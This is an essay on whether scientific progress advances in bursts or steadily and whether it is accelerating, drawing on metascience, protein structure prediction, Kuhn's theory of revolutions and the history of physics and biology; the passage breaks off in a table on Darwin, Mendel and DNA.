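# Does science advance in bursts or steadily, and is it speeding up?

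## Progress, its rate and its shape

Historians, philosophers and economists study the rate of scientific progress, as does the younger field of metascience, which uses research methods to study research itself. They disagree about whether knowledge and technique advance in bursts separated by long flat stretches or along smooth curves, and about whether the advance is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. Much of the disagreement arises because people measure different things and mean different things by "faster".

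How science progresses matters particularly to forecasters of artificial intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that outdoes any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the expected result an intelligence explosion. This is a claim about the future pace of research, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats it as a question about growth rates. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks how much a mind gains when it reinvests its abilities in improving minds. There is little evidence for answering that question except how research has progressed so far, with humans doing nearly all of it.

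### Input, output, performance and understanding

Research input is what goes into research, whether researchers, money or computing capacity. Research output is what researchers write, mostly articles and patents. Performance is what people can do, and understanding is what they can explain. A progress measure is the quantity someone uses to represent progress, and the choice matters because these quantities can change at very different rates.

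Protein structure prediction is one example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and for half a century biologists have tried to compute the shape from the chain's sequence. The input was decades of work and many billions of dollars of public money, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). Output grew as well. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures determined by experiment, opened in 1971 and has grown to more than 200,000 entries, according to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (Rennie and Oliver, 2025).

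Performance followed a different path. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has given prediction teams the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and assessors have scored the predictions without knowing which team made them. The main score runs from 0 to 100. A score around 20 means a largely random model, around 50 a model with the right overall layout, and above 95 a model as accurate as one from experiment. According to Lupas and colleagues, scores improved up to the fifth contest, in 2002, and then largely stood still until the twelfth, in 2016. In 2018 the best scores for hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. In 2020 AlphaFold2, a program from Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind, usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, and its median score across all proteins was 92.4.

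Understanding of how proteins fold seems to have advanced least. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. Rennie and Oliver treat these as distinct problems, because a program can predict structures without any account of folding, even though a complete account would also yield the structures. In 2022 *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* reported that biologists still could not accurately predict the pathway a protein takes as it folds. Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics the objection that a real solution implies understanding, but they too list the folding pathway among the things outside AlphaFold2's scope.

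For science as a whole, input and output are the easiest things to count, and even there the verdict depends on the denominator. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, compared 2000 with 2021. Publications worldwide roughly tripled. University research spending in 47 countries also roughly tripled, while the number of university researchers only doubled. Measured against money, then, output has hovered around the same level since about 2003. Measured against people it rose by 65%, from 2.0 papers per researcher to 3.3, with no further growth after 2015. (The ratios are rough, since they set the whole world's papers against the inputs of a large group of countries.)

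Counts of papers and citations don't measure what the papers contain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto makes this the central objection to defining progress by such counts. A much-cited paper has certainly influenced its field, but it may have led it in the wrong direction. Citation measures can also underrate important work. The disruption index, for example, scores a paper highly if later authors cite it and not the work it built on. The New World's *Critical Mass* points out that the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, which won its makers a Nobel prize, would score low. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that researchers still dispute how much of an apparent long decline in the index comes from references missing from a database.

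Another way to measure progress is to count discoveries, but the count depends on how finely one describes each result. Alexander, Hickox and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *What drives the growth of black holes*, when they tried to judge a decade of progress in their area of astronomy. They noted that one experiment can yield one discovery or fifty, and that one conceptual revolution might outweigh a thousand routine findings. They relied instead on specialists, who compared the state of the field with a 2012 review on a "know it when you see it" principle. This approach is sensible because specialists read the content that a count leaves out, but it is hard to repeat across centuries, and people who rate their own field may be generous.

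### What makes one theory better than the last

Choosing a measure of progress raises an older philosophical question about what scientific progress is. Dellsén introduces it in *Scientific Progress* with the history of the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson found electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford found a nucleus, Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons could have only certain fixed energies, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger proposed a fully quantum theory. Most people would call each step an improvement. Yet every theory before Schrödinger's was strictly speaking false, and his may be too, so progress cannot consist only of finding true theories.

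Karl Popper and Niiniluoto hold that later theories were progress because they were closer to the truth. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, and the philosopher Larry Laudan hold that they were progress because they solved more problems. Bohr, for example, could explain why hydrogen gives off light at certain fixed wavelengths, which Rutherford could not. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, meaning claims that are true, believed and backed by evidence. Dellsén prefers to define progress as growth in understanding, which happens when scientists can correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before.

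All of these accounts have awkward cases. If solving problems is enough, a false theory that "solves" an imaginary problem counts as progress. Bird's example is the medieval scholar Nicole Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory's closeness to the truth appears to depend on the language used to state it, so a step forward in one vocabulary may be a step back in another. Bird has to find something strictly true in each false theory before he can say that anyone knew it. His account also has to count well-documented coincidences as advances, such as the one between stork numbers and births outside hospitals around Berlin. Dellsén would not count that coincidence, but he would count an explanation that nobody has yet justified, which Bird considers far too generous.

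None of the accounts supplies a usable unit of progress, which is the bigger difficulty for questions of pace. Niiniluoto defines a degree of truthlikeness between 0 and 1, but calculating it requires already knowing the whole truth, and the estimates used instead rest on probabilities that may themselves mislead. We can say that Bohr's model of the atom improved on Rutherford's, but not that it was twice as large an improvement as Rutherford's was on Thomson's. People who draw curves of progress therefore plot something cruder, usually a performance record, a count or a survey of experts, and hope that it roughly tracks what they care about.

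### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises, and the doubling times shrink towards a finite date. Suppose three quantities all start at 100 and grow at first by 2% a year, and that in the hyperbolic case the percentage rate rises in proportion to the level:

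| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 150 | 164 | 200 |
| 40 | 180 | 221 | 500 |
| 49 | 198 | 264 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 300 | 724 | none |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the formula reaches infinity at year 50. No real quantity can do that, so hyperbolic growth must end at some point. Exponential growth also meets limits, but later. Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science in the 1960s, remarked that if the scientific workforce grew another hundredfold, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted by Tijssen and colleagues).

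The three curves are almost impossible to tell apart early on. After five years they stand at 110, 110.4 and 111.1, and these differences are smaller than the noise in any real measurement. Longer series do not always settle the matter either. Tijssen and colleagues report that publications in one large database grew at a compound rate of 5.5% a year between 2000 and 2021. They also cite Kang and colleagues, who used a much bigger collection going back to 1800 and found linear growth, whereas Price had found exponential growth.

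Other terms describe interruptions. A plateau is a long period with little or no gain on a progress measure. A burst is a short period that holds a large share of the total gain. A discontinuity is a single jump above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record stands at 100, has been rising by 2 points a year and jumps to 150, the jump is worth 25 years. Had the record been growing by 2% a year, the same jump would be worth only about 20, so the size depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. This calculation is of little use after a real plateau, because the earlier rate is close to zero. The 2018 jump in protein scores, for example, could equal almost any number of years.

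Some of the steps come from the measure itself. A frontier record, the best result so far on a task, changes only when somebody beats it, so a day-by-day plot looks like a staircase even if researchers are working steadily. A score with a ceiling misleads in a different way. The protein score stops at 100, so its curve has to flatten near the top even if biologists keep learning just as fast.

### Two meanings of "accelerating"

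Whether progress has accelerated can depend on whether it is measured by the yearly gain or by the percentage growth rate. At a steady 2% a year from a level of 100, the first year's gain is 2. After a century the level is about 724 and the yearly gain is about 14.5, roughly seven times larger, though the growth rate hasn't changed. Under linear growth, the yearly gain stays at 2 while the growth rate falls from 2% to under 0.7% over the same century. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If the yearly gain rises from 2 to 4 while the level goes from 100 to 400, the gain has doubled and the growth rate has halved.

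The same ambiguity affects research productivity, which is progress per unit of research input. Suppose that over the same century of 2% growth, the number of researchers rises about sevenfold, as does the yearly gain. Each researcher then adds as much per year at the end as at the start. But economists usually define progress as a percentage growth rate, and by that definition research productivity has fallen by 86%. Which definition is right depends on whether a fixed step forward becomes less valuable as the level rises, and that can't be settled by arithmetic alone.

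Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, also find that many per-person measures suggest a slowdown, while many totals look healthy. Growth of output per person has declined in several rich countries, but world output rose from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion. Part of that rise came from poorer countries adopting existing techniques, which many economists would not call scientific progress, so the totals are weaker evidence about the research frontier than their size suggests.

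Whether progress comes in bursts or smoothly is a separate question from whether it is speeding up. A technology that improved only in sudden doublings, the first after 50 years, the next after 25 and the third after 12, would be advancing in bursts and accelerating. One whose growth rate drifted from 3% a year down to 1% over a century, without any jumps, would be advancing smoothly but slowing down in percentage terms. So evidence that discoveries come in bursts does not show that the next burst will come sooner, and progress can be smooth without keeping a steady pace.

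### Scale and time resolution

Much of the apparent shape of a curve depends on the scale of the graph. Equal distances up the page stand for equal amounts on an ordinary scale, but for equal multiples on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, linear growth gradually flattens, and hyperbolic growth still curves upwards.

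Over long periods, an ordinary scale is more misleading than a logarithmic one. If something grows by exactly 2% a year for 500 years, the first four centuries fill only the bottom 14% of an ordinary graph's height, and the last 35 years account for half of the gain. The curve looks like a long plateau followed by an explosion, and it even fits the definition of a burst, although the growth rate never changed. Anyone who claims to have found a burst in a growing quantity should therefore show that it also appears on a logarithmic scale.

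The choice of time scale matters just as much. Cowen and Southwood describe the last few thousand years as a very long stagnation in living standards, followed by a huge burst after the Industrial Revolution in which productivity rose at least 25-fold. Over 250 years, a 25-fold rise is about 1.3% a year, which few people living through it would have called a burst. On a scale of decades, growth has slowed. Cowen and Southwood quote the economist Robert Gordon's figures for the United States, where growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016. These descriptions can all be true at once. In 1906 the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem compared science to a rising tide, whose waves advance and retreat while the water beneath them rises slowly and constantly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

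The protein contests can be made to look steady in the same way. Scores for the hardest proteins were roughly 40 in 2002 and above 80 in 2020. Someone who had only those two results would infer a rise of a little over two points a year and miss the fourteen flat years. The leap was itself made up of smaller steps that the scores don't show. Lupas and colleagues trace it to an old idea, that amino acids which mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. From about 2010, better statistics separated real contacts from spurious ones, and in 2017 researchers showed that deep learning could turn the contacts into distances. Much of that work took place while the contest scores were barely moving.

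## The history of physics and the idea of scientific revolutions

Arguments about whether science advances in bursts often begin with physics, because the best-known theory of bursts took most of its examples from physics. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that a mature science goes through long periods of routine work, which end when a crisis leads researchers to replace their basic theory. He had trained as a physicist and left biology out, partly because he knew less about it. The particle physicist Steven Weinberg (1998), in *The Revolution That Didn't Happen*, recalls finding the book exciting but denies that physics has had a revolution of Kuhn's kind since Newton.

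### How a revolution happens, according to Kuhn

In Kuhn's account, a science begins with rival schools that disagree about the basics. Before Newton, some researchers thought that objects gave off particles of light, others that objects altered the medium between themselves and the eye, and still others that the eye gave off something too. Newton's *Opticks* won nearly everyone over to the view that light consists of particles. Kuhn calls such an achievement a paradigm. It must be impressive enough to draw researchers away from the rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Students then learn the field from the paradigm and seldom argue about fundamentals afterwards.

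The work that follows is normal science, and most scientists spend their whole careers on it. They measure things more precisely, extend the theory to new cases and clear up mismatches between theory and observation. These tasks resemble puzzles, because researchers assume that a solution exists and blame themselves if they can't find it. Kuhn considers this narrowness efficient, because retooling takes a lot of work in science, as it does in manufacturing, and a field moves fastest while its members trust the tools they have.

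Eventually, scientists get a result that doesn't fit, which Kuhn calls an anomaly. He illustrates how hard anomalies are to notice with a 1949 experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They showed playing cards to people for a fraction of a second, including a few in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At first people confidently identified the altered cards as ordinary ones. With longer exposures they hesitated, and most eventually worked out what was wrong. But even at forty times the exposure needed to recognise normal cards, people misidentified more than a tenth of the altered ones.

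Most anomalies do not lead to a crisis. For sixty years after Newton first calculated how the moon's closest point to the earth shifts, the predicted motion was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics. An anomaly becomes a crisis only if it touches something fundamental, blocks a practical use or goes unresolved for too long despite the efforts of the best researchers. Researchers then patch the theory in so many incompatible ways that they no longer agree on what it is. During one such crisis, a few months before Werner Heisenberg's 1925 breakthrough in quantum theory, Wolfgang Pauli told a friend that he wished he had been a film comedian instead.

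Kuhn insists that scientists never drop a paradigm just because it conflicts with the evidence. They also need another one to replace it, and no proof can settle the choice, since a new theory has usually solved only a few problems and its early supporters are trusting it to solve more. He calls successive paradigms incommensurable, meaning that no neutral standard fully applies to both. Their supporters disagree about which problems matter. Newton's critics, for example, wanted to know what caused gravity, and he offered only a law. Supporters of different paradigms also use the same words differently, as with mass, which is constant in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Kuhn even claims that the two camps work in different worlds, though he admits that he can't explain what this means.

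The incommensurability is only partial, however. He thinks it makes good sense to ask which of two theories fits the facts better. For example, the older theory of combustion held that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. Few of Antoine Lavoisier's contemporaries took more than a decade to decide that his oxygen theory fitted the facts better.

Kuhn thinks knowledge accumulates quickly during normal science, so it isn't quite a plateau between revolutionary bursts. On his account, measurements and applications should accumulate while the basic theory stays the same, and the theory should then change in a comparatively short time. In his examples, the breakdown usually starts no more than a decade or two before the new theory appears. He also says that a revolution is seldom one person's work and never happens overnight. Since a revolution can discard good answers as well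 as bad ones, he offers no scale for measuring the size of the step, and his account doesn't imply that revolutions should become more frequent. Testing it on real cases requires finding out separately when someone proposed a theory, when the supporting measurements arrived and when the profession accepted it.

### Copernicus to Newton

The standard example of a scientific revolution took 144 years. It began in 1543, when Nicolaus Copernicus published his sun-centred astronomy, and ended in 1687, when Isaac Newton published his laws of motion and gravity.

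Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, but the earth-centred system then had no problems that his idea could have solved. Ptolemy's version, built from combinations of circles, predicted the positions of the planets well. Whenever astronomers adjusted the circles to correct an error, another tended to appear elsewhere. According to Kuhn, the system's complexity grew far faster than its accuracy, and by the early sixteenth century many of Europe's best astronomers thought it was failing.

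Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it won few converts for almost a century after his death. Johannes Kepler improved the predictions by replacing circles with ellipses in 1609, and he published much more accurate planetary tables in 1627. Telescope observations had a quicker effect. Within a few years of 1609, observers had seen mountains on the moon, phases of Venus and countless unsuspected stars, which persuaded many people, especially outside astronomy. Newton's work took more than half a century to win general acceptance, and resistance lasted longest in continental Europe.

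So 1543 hardly stands out if we measure progress by accuracy, and if we measure it by acceptance, the change took about two hundred years. Only the telescope observations were sudden in the ordinary sense. Still, the 144 years from 1543 to 1687 are short compared with the roughly 1,400 between Ptolemy and Copernicus. On a scale of millennia this was a burst, although an astronomer living at the time would have seen slow change with a few dramatic years.

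### Electromagnetism

In 1820 Hans Christian Oersted discovered that an electric current produces magnetism, and by the end of that year Jean-Baptiste Biot, Félix Savart and André-Marie Ampère had described the effect mathematically. The next steps took longer. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a changing magnetic field produces a current. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described electricity and magnetism with one set of equations and concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s.

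Kuhn thinks that Maxwell's equations were as revolutionary as Einstein's for the much smaller group of specialists they affected. Lord Kelvin never accepted the theory. But it is hard to find a single moment of upheaval. Maxwell still believed that electromagnetic waves travelled through a mechanical medium, the ether, and his 1873 treatise relies on the ether so heavily that physicists today struggle to read the book. Weinberg dates the mature theory, which does without the ether, to about 1900, eighty years after Oersted's discovery. For part of that time, British physicists wrote equations for fields while their continental colleagues wrote equations for forces acting at a distance. The two sets of equations turned out to be mathematically equivalent.

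### The years from 1895 to 1930

The best case for a burst is physics from 1895 to 1930. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895, Henri Becquerel found radioactivity in 1896 and J. J. Thomson found the electron in 1897. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913, and Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger produced two versions of quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. By 1930 physicists had new basic theories of matter, light, space, time and gravity. Physicists who compare Nobel-winning discoveries tend to rate those of this period highly.

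Acceptance was also fast by earlier standards. Weinberg notes that Bohr's 1913 explanation of the hydrogen spectrum convinced physicists generally that quantum theory was promising. After 1925, when quantum mechanics turned out to work for any atom's spectrum, it became the subject that young physicists had to learn. That took about a dozen years, compared with a century for Copernicus's theory.

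Yet the problems were old. Once physicists accepted around 1815 that light was a wave, they needed an ether to carry it, and they tried without success to detect the earth's motion through it. Augustin-Jean Fresnel, George Stokes and others explained the failures by supposing that moving bodies drag some of the ether along. According to Kuhn, this caused no alarm until the 1890s, when physicists tried to fit ether drag into Maxwell's theory and found it very difficult. Hendrik Lorentz, George FitzGerald and others proposed competing repairs, and special relativity followed in 1905. The problem was thus some 75 years old when the 15-year crisis began. Spectroscopists had likewise mapped huge numbers of spectral lines before Bohr could explain any of them.

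Physicists learned a lot in the century before 1895, which produced thermodynamics, the wave theory of light and electromagnetism, but the foundations of physics changed unusually fast after that date. The New World points out that some people at the time expected little more than gains in precision, though the legend that Lord Kelvin declared physics finished is probably false. Those who expected so little were wrong about what was coming.

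### The Standard Model

The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every force between them except gravity. Sheldon Glashow, Weinberg and Abdus Salam developed its unified account of electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force between 1961 and 1968. In 1971 Gerard 't Hooft showed that such theories give sensible, finite answers, and by 1973 theorists had a similar theory of the strong nuclear force. After experiments in 1973 and 1974 supported the model, most physicists accepted it within a few years.

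The surprises of those years came mainly from experiments, especially the discovery of a new particle that two American laboratories announced in November 1974. The mathematics had been developing since the late 1920s. Accelerator physicists had spent two decades discovering new particles, and in 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had independently found a scheme that sorted many of them into families. Weinberg had published his part of the theory in 1967, but few people noticed it at first.

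Cosmology changed more abruptly. Weinberg remembers that most researchers in the field backed one theory of the universe and dismissed the others as dogma. Around 1970 he asked the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén whether certain effects would have occurred in the early universe. Alfvén asked if the question assumed the Big Bang and, when told that it did, declined to discuss it. Astronomers had already made the decisive measurement in 1965, when they found the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Less than a decade after that discovery, the Big Bang theory had its modern form and wide support.

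### Evolution instead of revolution

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin preferred to compare science with biological evolution. Each generation of researchers proposes many variants of the ideas it inherited. The profession keeps some and teaches them to the next generation, and the rest die out. According to *More on Stephen Toulmin and Kuhn* (2018), large transformations such as the one from Copernicus to Newton were neither rapid nor irrational and left much of science undisturbed. Kuhn had supposedly conceded the point by 1965, when he began to speak of frequent "micro-revolutions" instead of rare upheavals.

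The charge that Kuhn retreated is only partly fair, since he had already written in 1962 that a revolution may affect a handful of specialists. But it does expose a weakness in his account. If revolutions come in every size and small ones are common, a graph of progress could look almost smooth, and the contrast between normal and revolutionary science becomes less sharp. The remaining question is how much of the total gain comes from the few largest steps, which can't be settled by philosophical argument. Kuhn moved towards an evolutionary view late in his career, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*. But evolution can be uneven, since a population can change slowly for a long time and then quickly. Toulmin's comparison with evolution is therefore a stronger argument against total breaks than against bursts.

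Selecting among theories also requires standards. Toulmin, in *Conceptual Revolutions in Science*, observes that people judge theories much as they judge conduct, and that one can ask what standards they use in both cases. If those standards changed completely in a revolution, physicists could not compare the theories from before and after it. Weinberg says he saw no sign of such a change in forty years of research on elementary particles. Physicists still want a theory with simple general principles that accounts naturally for the data. Their tastes have shifted gradually, for instance towards principles of invariance, according to which the laws of nature look the same from different points of view.

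Weinberg's main argument is that the "hard" part of a theory, meaning its equations and a practical understanding of their symbols and range, survives changes in the "soft" part, the picture of reality that people use to explain why the equations work. Physicists gave up the ether but kept Maxwell's equations, and they also kept Newton's. In relativity a moving body's momentum is larger than Newton's formula gives by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c the speed of light. At the earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres a second, the two formulas differ by about five parts in a billion. By this measure, Einstein extended Newton's theory to high speeds while changing almost nothing at low ones.

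Kuhn had anticipated the argument that Newton's theory survives as a low-speed approximation to Einstein's. He replied that the low-speed version of Einstein's equations only looks like Newton's theory, because "mass" and "space" keep their Einsteinian meanings. He also warned that any theory can be rescued by restricting it to the cases where it worked. Even phlogiston theory explained why things burn and why metals resemble one another. Weinberg finds the point about meanings remarkably weak, because the equations work equally well whether or not their users know they are approximate. The phlogiston objection is better, but it only slightly weakens Weinberg's case, because engineers use Newton's equations every day, while chemists no longer use phlogiston even for the cases it once explained.

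Weinberg seems right that predictive power has accumulated in physics since Newton, though Kuhn also seems right that beliefs about what the world contains sometimes do not accumulate. Weinberg thinks only the change from Aristotle's physics to Newton's fits Kuhn's description, and it took many centuries. A letter to The New York Review of Books, which had published Weinberg's essay, objected that he shared some common misconceptions about Kuhn, who had vehemently denied making science irrational. That correction is fair, but it does not refute the argument about approximations.

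### New branches that are easy at first

In 1962 the physicist and historian Gerald Holton offered a model that allows for both bursts and steady growth. He began by imagining researchers as explorers looking for islands in an ocean of fixed size. The first explorers find islands easily. Their success attracts others, who exchange advice and search faster, until so few islands remain that people leave. Holton thought this described single topics quite well. Oersted's discovery set off a rush in 1820, but by the time of Maxwell's treatise in 1873 nobody expected anything fundamental from that line of work.

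The model can't describe science as a whole, which has kept growing, so Holton added that an island may turn out to be a peninsula of some larger land. For example, Röntgen appeared to have covered the main properties of X-rays in 1895. In 1912 Max von Laue and two colleagues showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which transformed the study of both, and a year later Henry Moseley used X-ray spectra to study atomic structure. Something similar happened after Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie made ordinary elements radioactive in 1934. Their work led to one branch of research by Enrico Fermi and another by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who split the uranium nucleus.

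When a new branch opens, many of the most original researchers move to it and bring their old skills. They advance quickly at first, because so little has been done, and then more slowly. A single branch can level off within a few years while the field as a whole keeps growing, as happened with the energies of particle accelerators. The field's continued growth depends on new branches appearing, which Holton assumed would happen as researchers learned from other fields and built on what they found there.

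Holton's model fits the years around 1900 better than a story of one great crisis, since X-rays, radioactivity, relativity and quantum theory had partly separate origins. But the model is mostly qualitative, and Holton wrote it at the end of an exceptionally productive era. Anyone who draws a tree of successful discoveries afterwards will also tend to leave out the lines of research that failed. The model's main weakness is that it doesn't explain why there should always be another peninsula to explore.

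### The superconductor record

Progress in superconductivity can be measured by the highest temperature at which it occurs. An ordinary wire resists an electric current and wastes energy as heat, but some materials, called superconductors, lose all resistance below a critical temperature. Physicists give this temperature in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero, −273°C. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, at 4.2 K. Researchers then found other superconductors, and the record temperature rose slowly (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). In 1957 three physicists published a successful explanation, known from their initials as BCS theory, and other physicists took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K.

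In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity at around 30 K in a ceramic, a class of material that few people would have tried. The result startled theorists, but the temperature was not far above the existing trend. The big jump came the following year, when other researchers found a related ceramic that superconducted above 90 K. By 1988 the record was about 125 K. These later materials were much more practical because liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant that boils at 77 K, could keep them cold enough to superconduct.

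From 1911 to 1986 the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about a third of a kelvin a year. At that rate, the further 60 K would have taken roughly 175 years. At the constant percentage growth rate that fits the same two points, it would have taken only about 42. Grace, who looked for such jumps in 37 technologies, counts this one among those equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. She also suggests that the new material changed the rate of progress more than it caused a single step, which fits Holton's picture of a new branch. Progress in that branch soon became harder, too. The record at ordinary pressure reached about 133 K in 1993, and the last 8 K of that rise took five years.

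Kuhn's stages fit this case only in part. A result contradicted what physicists expected, but they hadn't been in crisis beforehand and didn't discard BCS theory afterwards. The expected temperature ceiling seems to have depended more on the materials people had in mind than on the theory. In 2015 Mikhail Eremets's group in Germany reported superconductivity at 203 K in hydrogen sulphide, and in 2019 at about 250 K in a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, both at pressures above a million atmospheres. Physicists generally think that the 1957 mechanism explains these materials, but they still have no agreed explanation for the ceramics.

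### Has fundamental physics stalled?

Several physicists think that their field has made no fundamental progress since the 1970s. Lee Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that theorists of his generation had produced no experimentally confirmed theory comparable to the Standard Model. He put much of the blame on string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and had attracted many of the best people without offering a decisive test. Using Kuhn's distinction, he also argued that physics needed a revolution but universities were hiring people whose talents suited normal science.

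In *Lost in Math* (2018), Sabine Hossenfelder instead blames theorists for relying too much on beauty, especially the feeling that a good theory shouldn't need finely adjusted constants. Many of them therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider, the giant accelerator near Geneva, to find a family of new particles. It has found the Higgs boson, which the Standard Model required, but none of these particles.

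People who reject the claim of a stall usually point to four discoveries:

| Discovery | Earlier theoretical idea | Observation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years |
| Neutrino mass | 1957, as a speculation | 1998 | 41 years |
| Dark energy | 1917, as an optional term in Einstein's equations | 1998 | 81 years |

The detections of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves confirmed theories that were already decades old, so they don't count against Smolin's complaint. The experiments were still superb, and the detectors that first picked up gravitational waves have since recorded many collisions between black holes that astronomers had no other way of seeing.

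Neutrino mass is a stronger counterexample. Neutrinos are very light particles that rarely interact with anything, and the original Standard Model gave them no mass. In 1998, an underground experiment in Japan showed that they have some. Physicists had searched for the masses for years, partly because theorists expected any deeper theory to imply them. Weinberg uses the case to argue that Kuhn exaggerated how often scientists doing normal science stumble on anomalies by chance. The discovery was new knowledge that contradicted the accepted theory, though physicists still don't know how neutrinos get their mass.

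Dark energy surprised most physicists. Two teams measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Einstein's equations allow a constant that would produce this acceleration, but nobody can explain its size. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported hints that dark energy changes over time. The evidence did not meet physicists' standard for a discovery.

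Observation has not stalled, but Smolin and Hossenfelder have a good case that theory has, though there is a less damning explanation than groupthink or a weakness for beauty. Weinberg notes that at low enough energies, any theory combining quantum mechanics with relativity will look like a field theory, which is the type of theory the Standard Model is. If unknown particles become important only at energies a thousand times higher than an experiment can reach, their effects typically shrink with the square of that ratio, to about one part in a million. The Standard Model could therefore keep passing nearly every test even if it only approximates a quite different theory. Theorists would then have plenty of ideas and few facts to choose between them. That would be odd in Kuhn's scheme, where rival theories multiply because stubborn results have discredited the old one.

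Fifty years is not exceptional by historical standards either. The ether problem went unsolved for longer, and The New World notes that chemists spent a century on tentative steps before Lavoisier. But far more people now work in physics, which makes the wait harder to dismiss. A theory that explained the constants in the Standard Model would be a clear sign that it had ended. Physicists have to measure at least eighteen of these constants because they can't derive them, including the masses of the electron and the quarks. Weinberg wrote in 1998 that physicists would instantly recognise a theory that explained those masses as an important step forward, but they still don't have one.

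## The history of biology: neglected discoveries, new instruments and gradual change

Kuhn left biology out of his account of scientific revolutions. Ernst Mayr (2004), in *Do Thomas Kuhn's Scientific Revolutions Take Place?*, examined several major theory changes in biology and found almost nothing that fitted Kuhn's cycle of routine work, crisis and replacement. Mayr had helped to build the modern theory of evolution in the 1940s and knew much of this history at first hand, though he also had his own views to defend.

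### Why Mayr thought biology was different

Mayr found that rival theories in biology often coexist for decades, whereas in Kuhn's account a revolution ends when one theory replaces another. After Darwin proposed natural selection in 1859, it competed for about eighty years with three other explanations of evolution. Lamarckians thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, saltationists thought that new types arise in sudden jumps, and supporters of orthogenesis thought that evolution has a built-in direction. Old methods can also survive alongside new ones. Naturalists once classified species by dividing large groups into smaller ones. In the late eighteenth century, they began instead to group similar species and combine those groups into larger ones, but they kept the old method for identifying specimens, and field guides still use it.

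Mayr also argues that new concepts change biology more than new discoveries do. Robert Remak and others unexpectedly found that new cells come only from the division of old ones, but this had little effect on theory. Biologists changed their minds about race, classification and the origin of species once they began to think of a species as a varied population instead of a fixed type. Mayr grants that Kuhn's pattern may suit physics, where a new theory often means a new universal law, but he thinks biology has no such laws.

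Finally, Mayr found changes of every size, from minor corrections to major upheavals. In the century before 1859, naturalists learned that the earth is very old, that species go extinct and that different regions have different animals. Kuhn would have to treat that century as normal science despite these discoveries. Mayr concluded that evolutionary biology has had quiet and lively periods, and that Kuhn's picture and the opposite one of slow, even progress are both wrong.

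His case against clean replacement is strong, but his case against normal science is weaker. He says only inactive branches of biology go without minor revolutions, but he doesn't count those inactive periods as normal science. By that rule, no period in biology could count as normal science. Kuhn also allowed for revolutions that affect only a few specialists, so small revolutions don't refute him.

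How large a revolution seems also depends on the judge's field. Mayr notes that plate tectonics transformed geology but required almost no changes to the account of bird distribution he had published in 1946. A single rating of a discovery's importance would have to average its effects across fields like these.

### Darwin, Mendel and DNA

Biologists usually give their great discoveries a single date. Most of them look slower if we also ask when the profession accepted the idea and when anyone first used it on a large scale:

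| Idea | First published | General acceptance | First large use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | 1859 | 1860s and 1870s | Evolutionary trees, from the 1860s |
| Natural selection | 1859 | 1930s and 1940s | Drug combinations against tuberculosis, about 1950 |
| Mendel's laws of inheritance | 1866 | 1900 to about 1915 | Hybrid maize, 1930s |
| DNA as the genetic material | 1944 | About 1953 | Human insulin from bacteria, 1982 |

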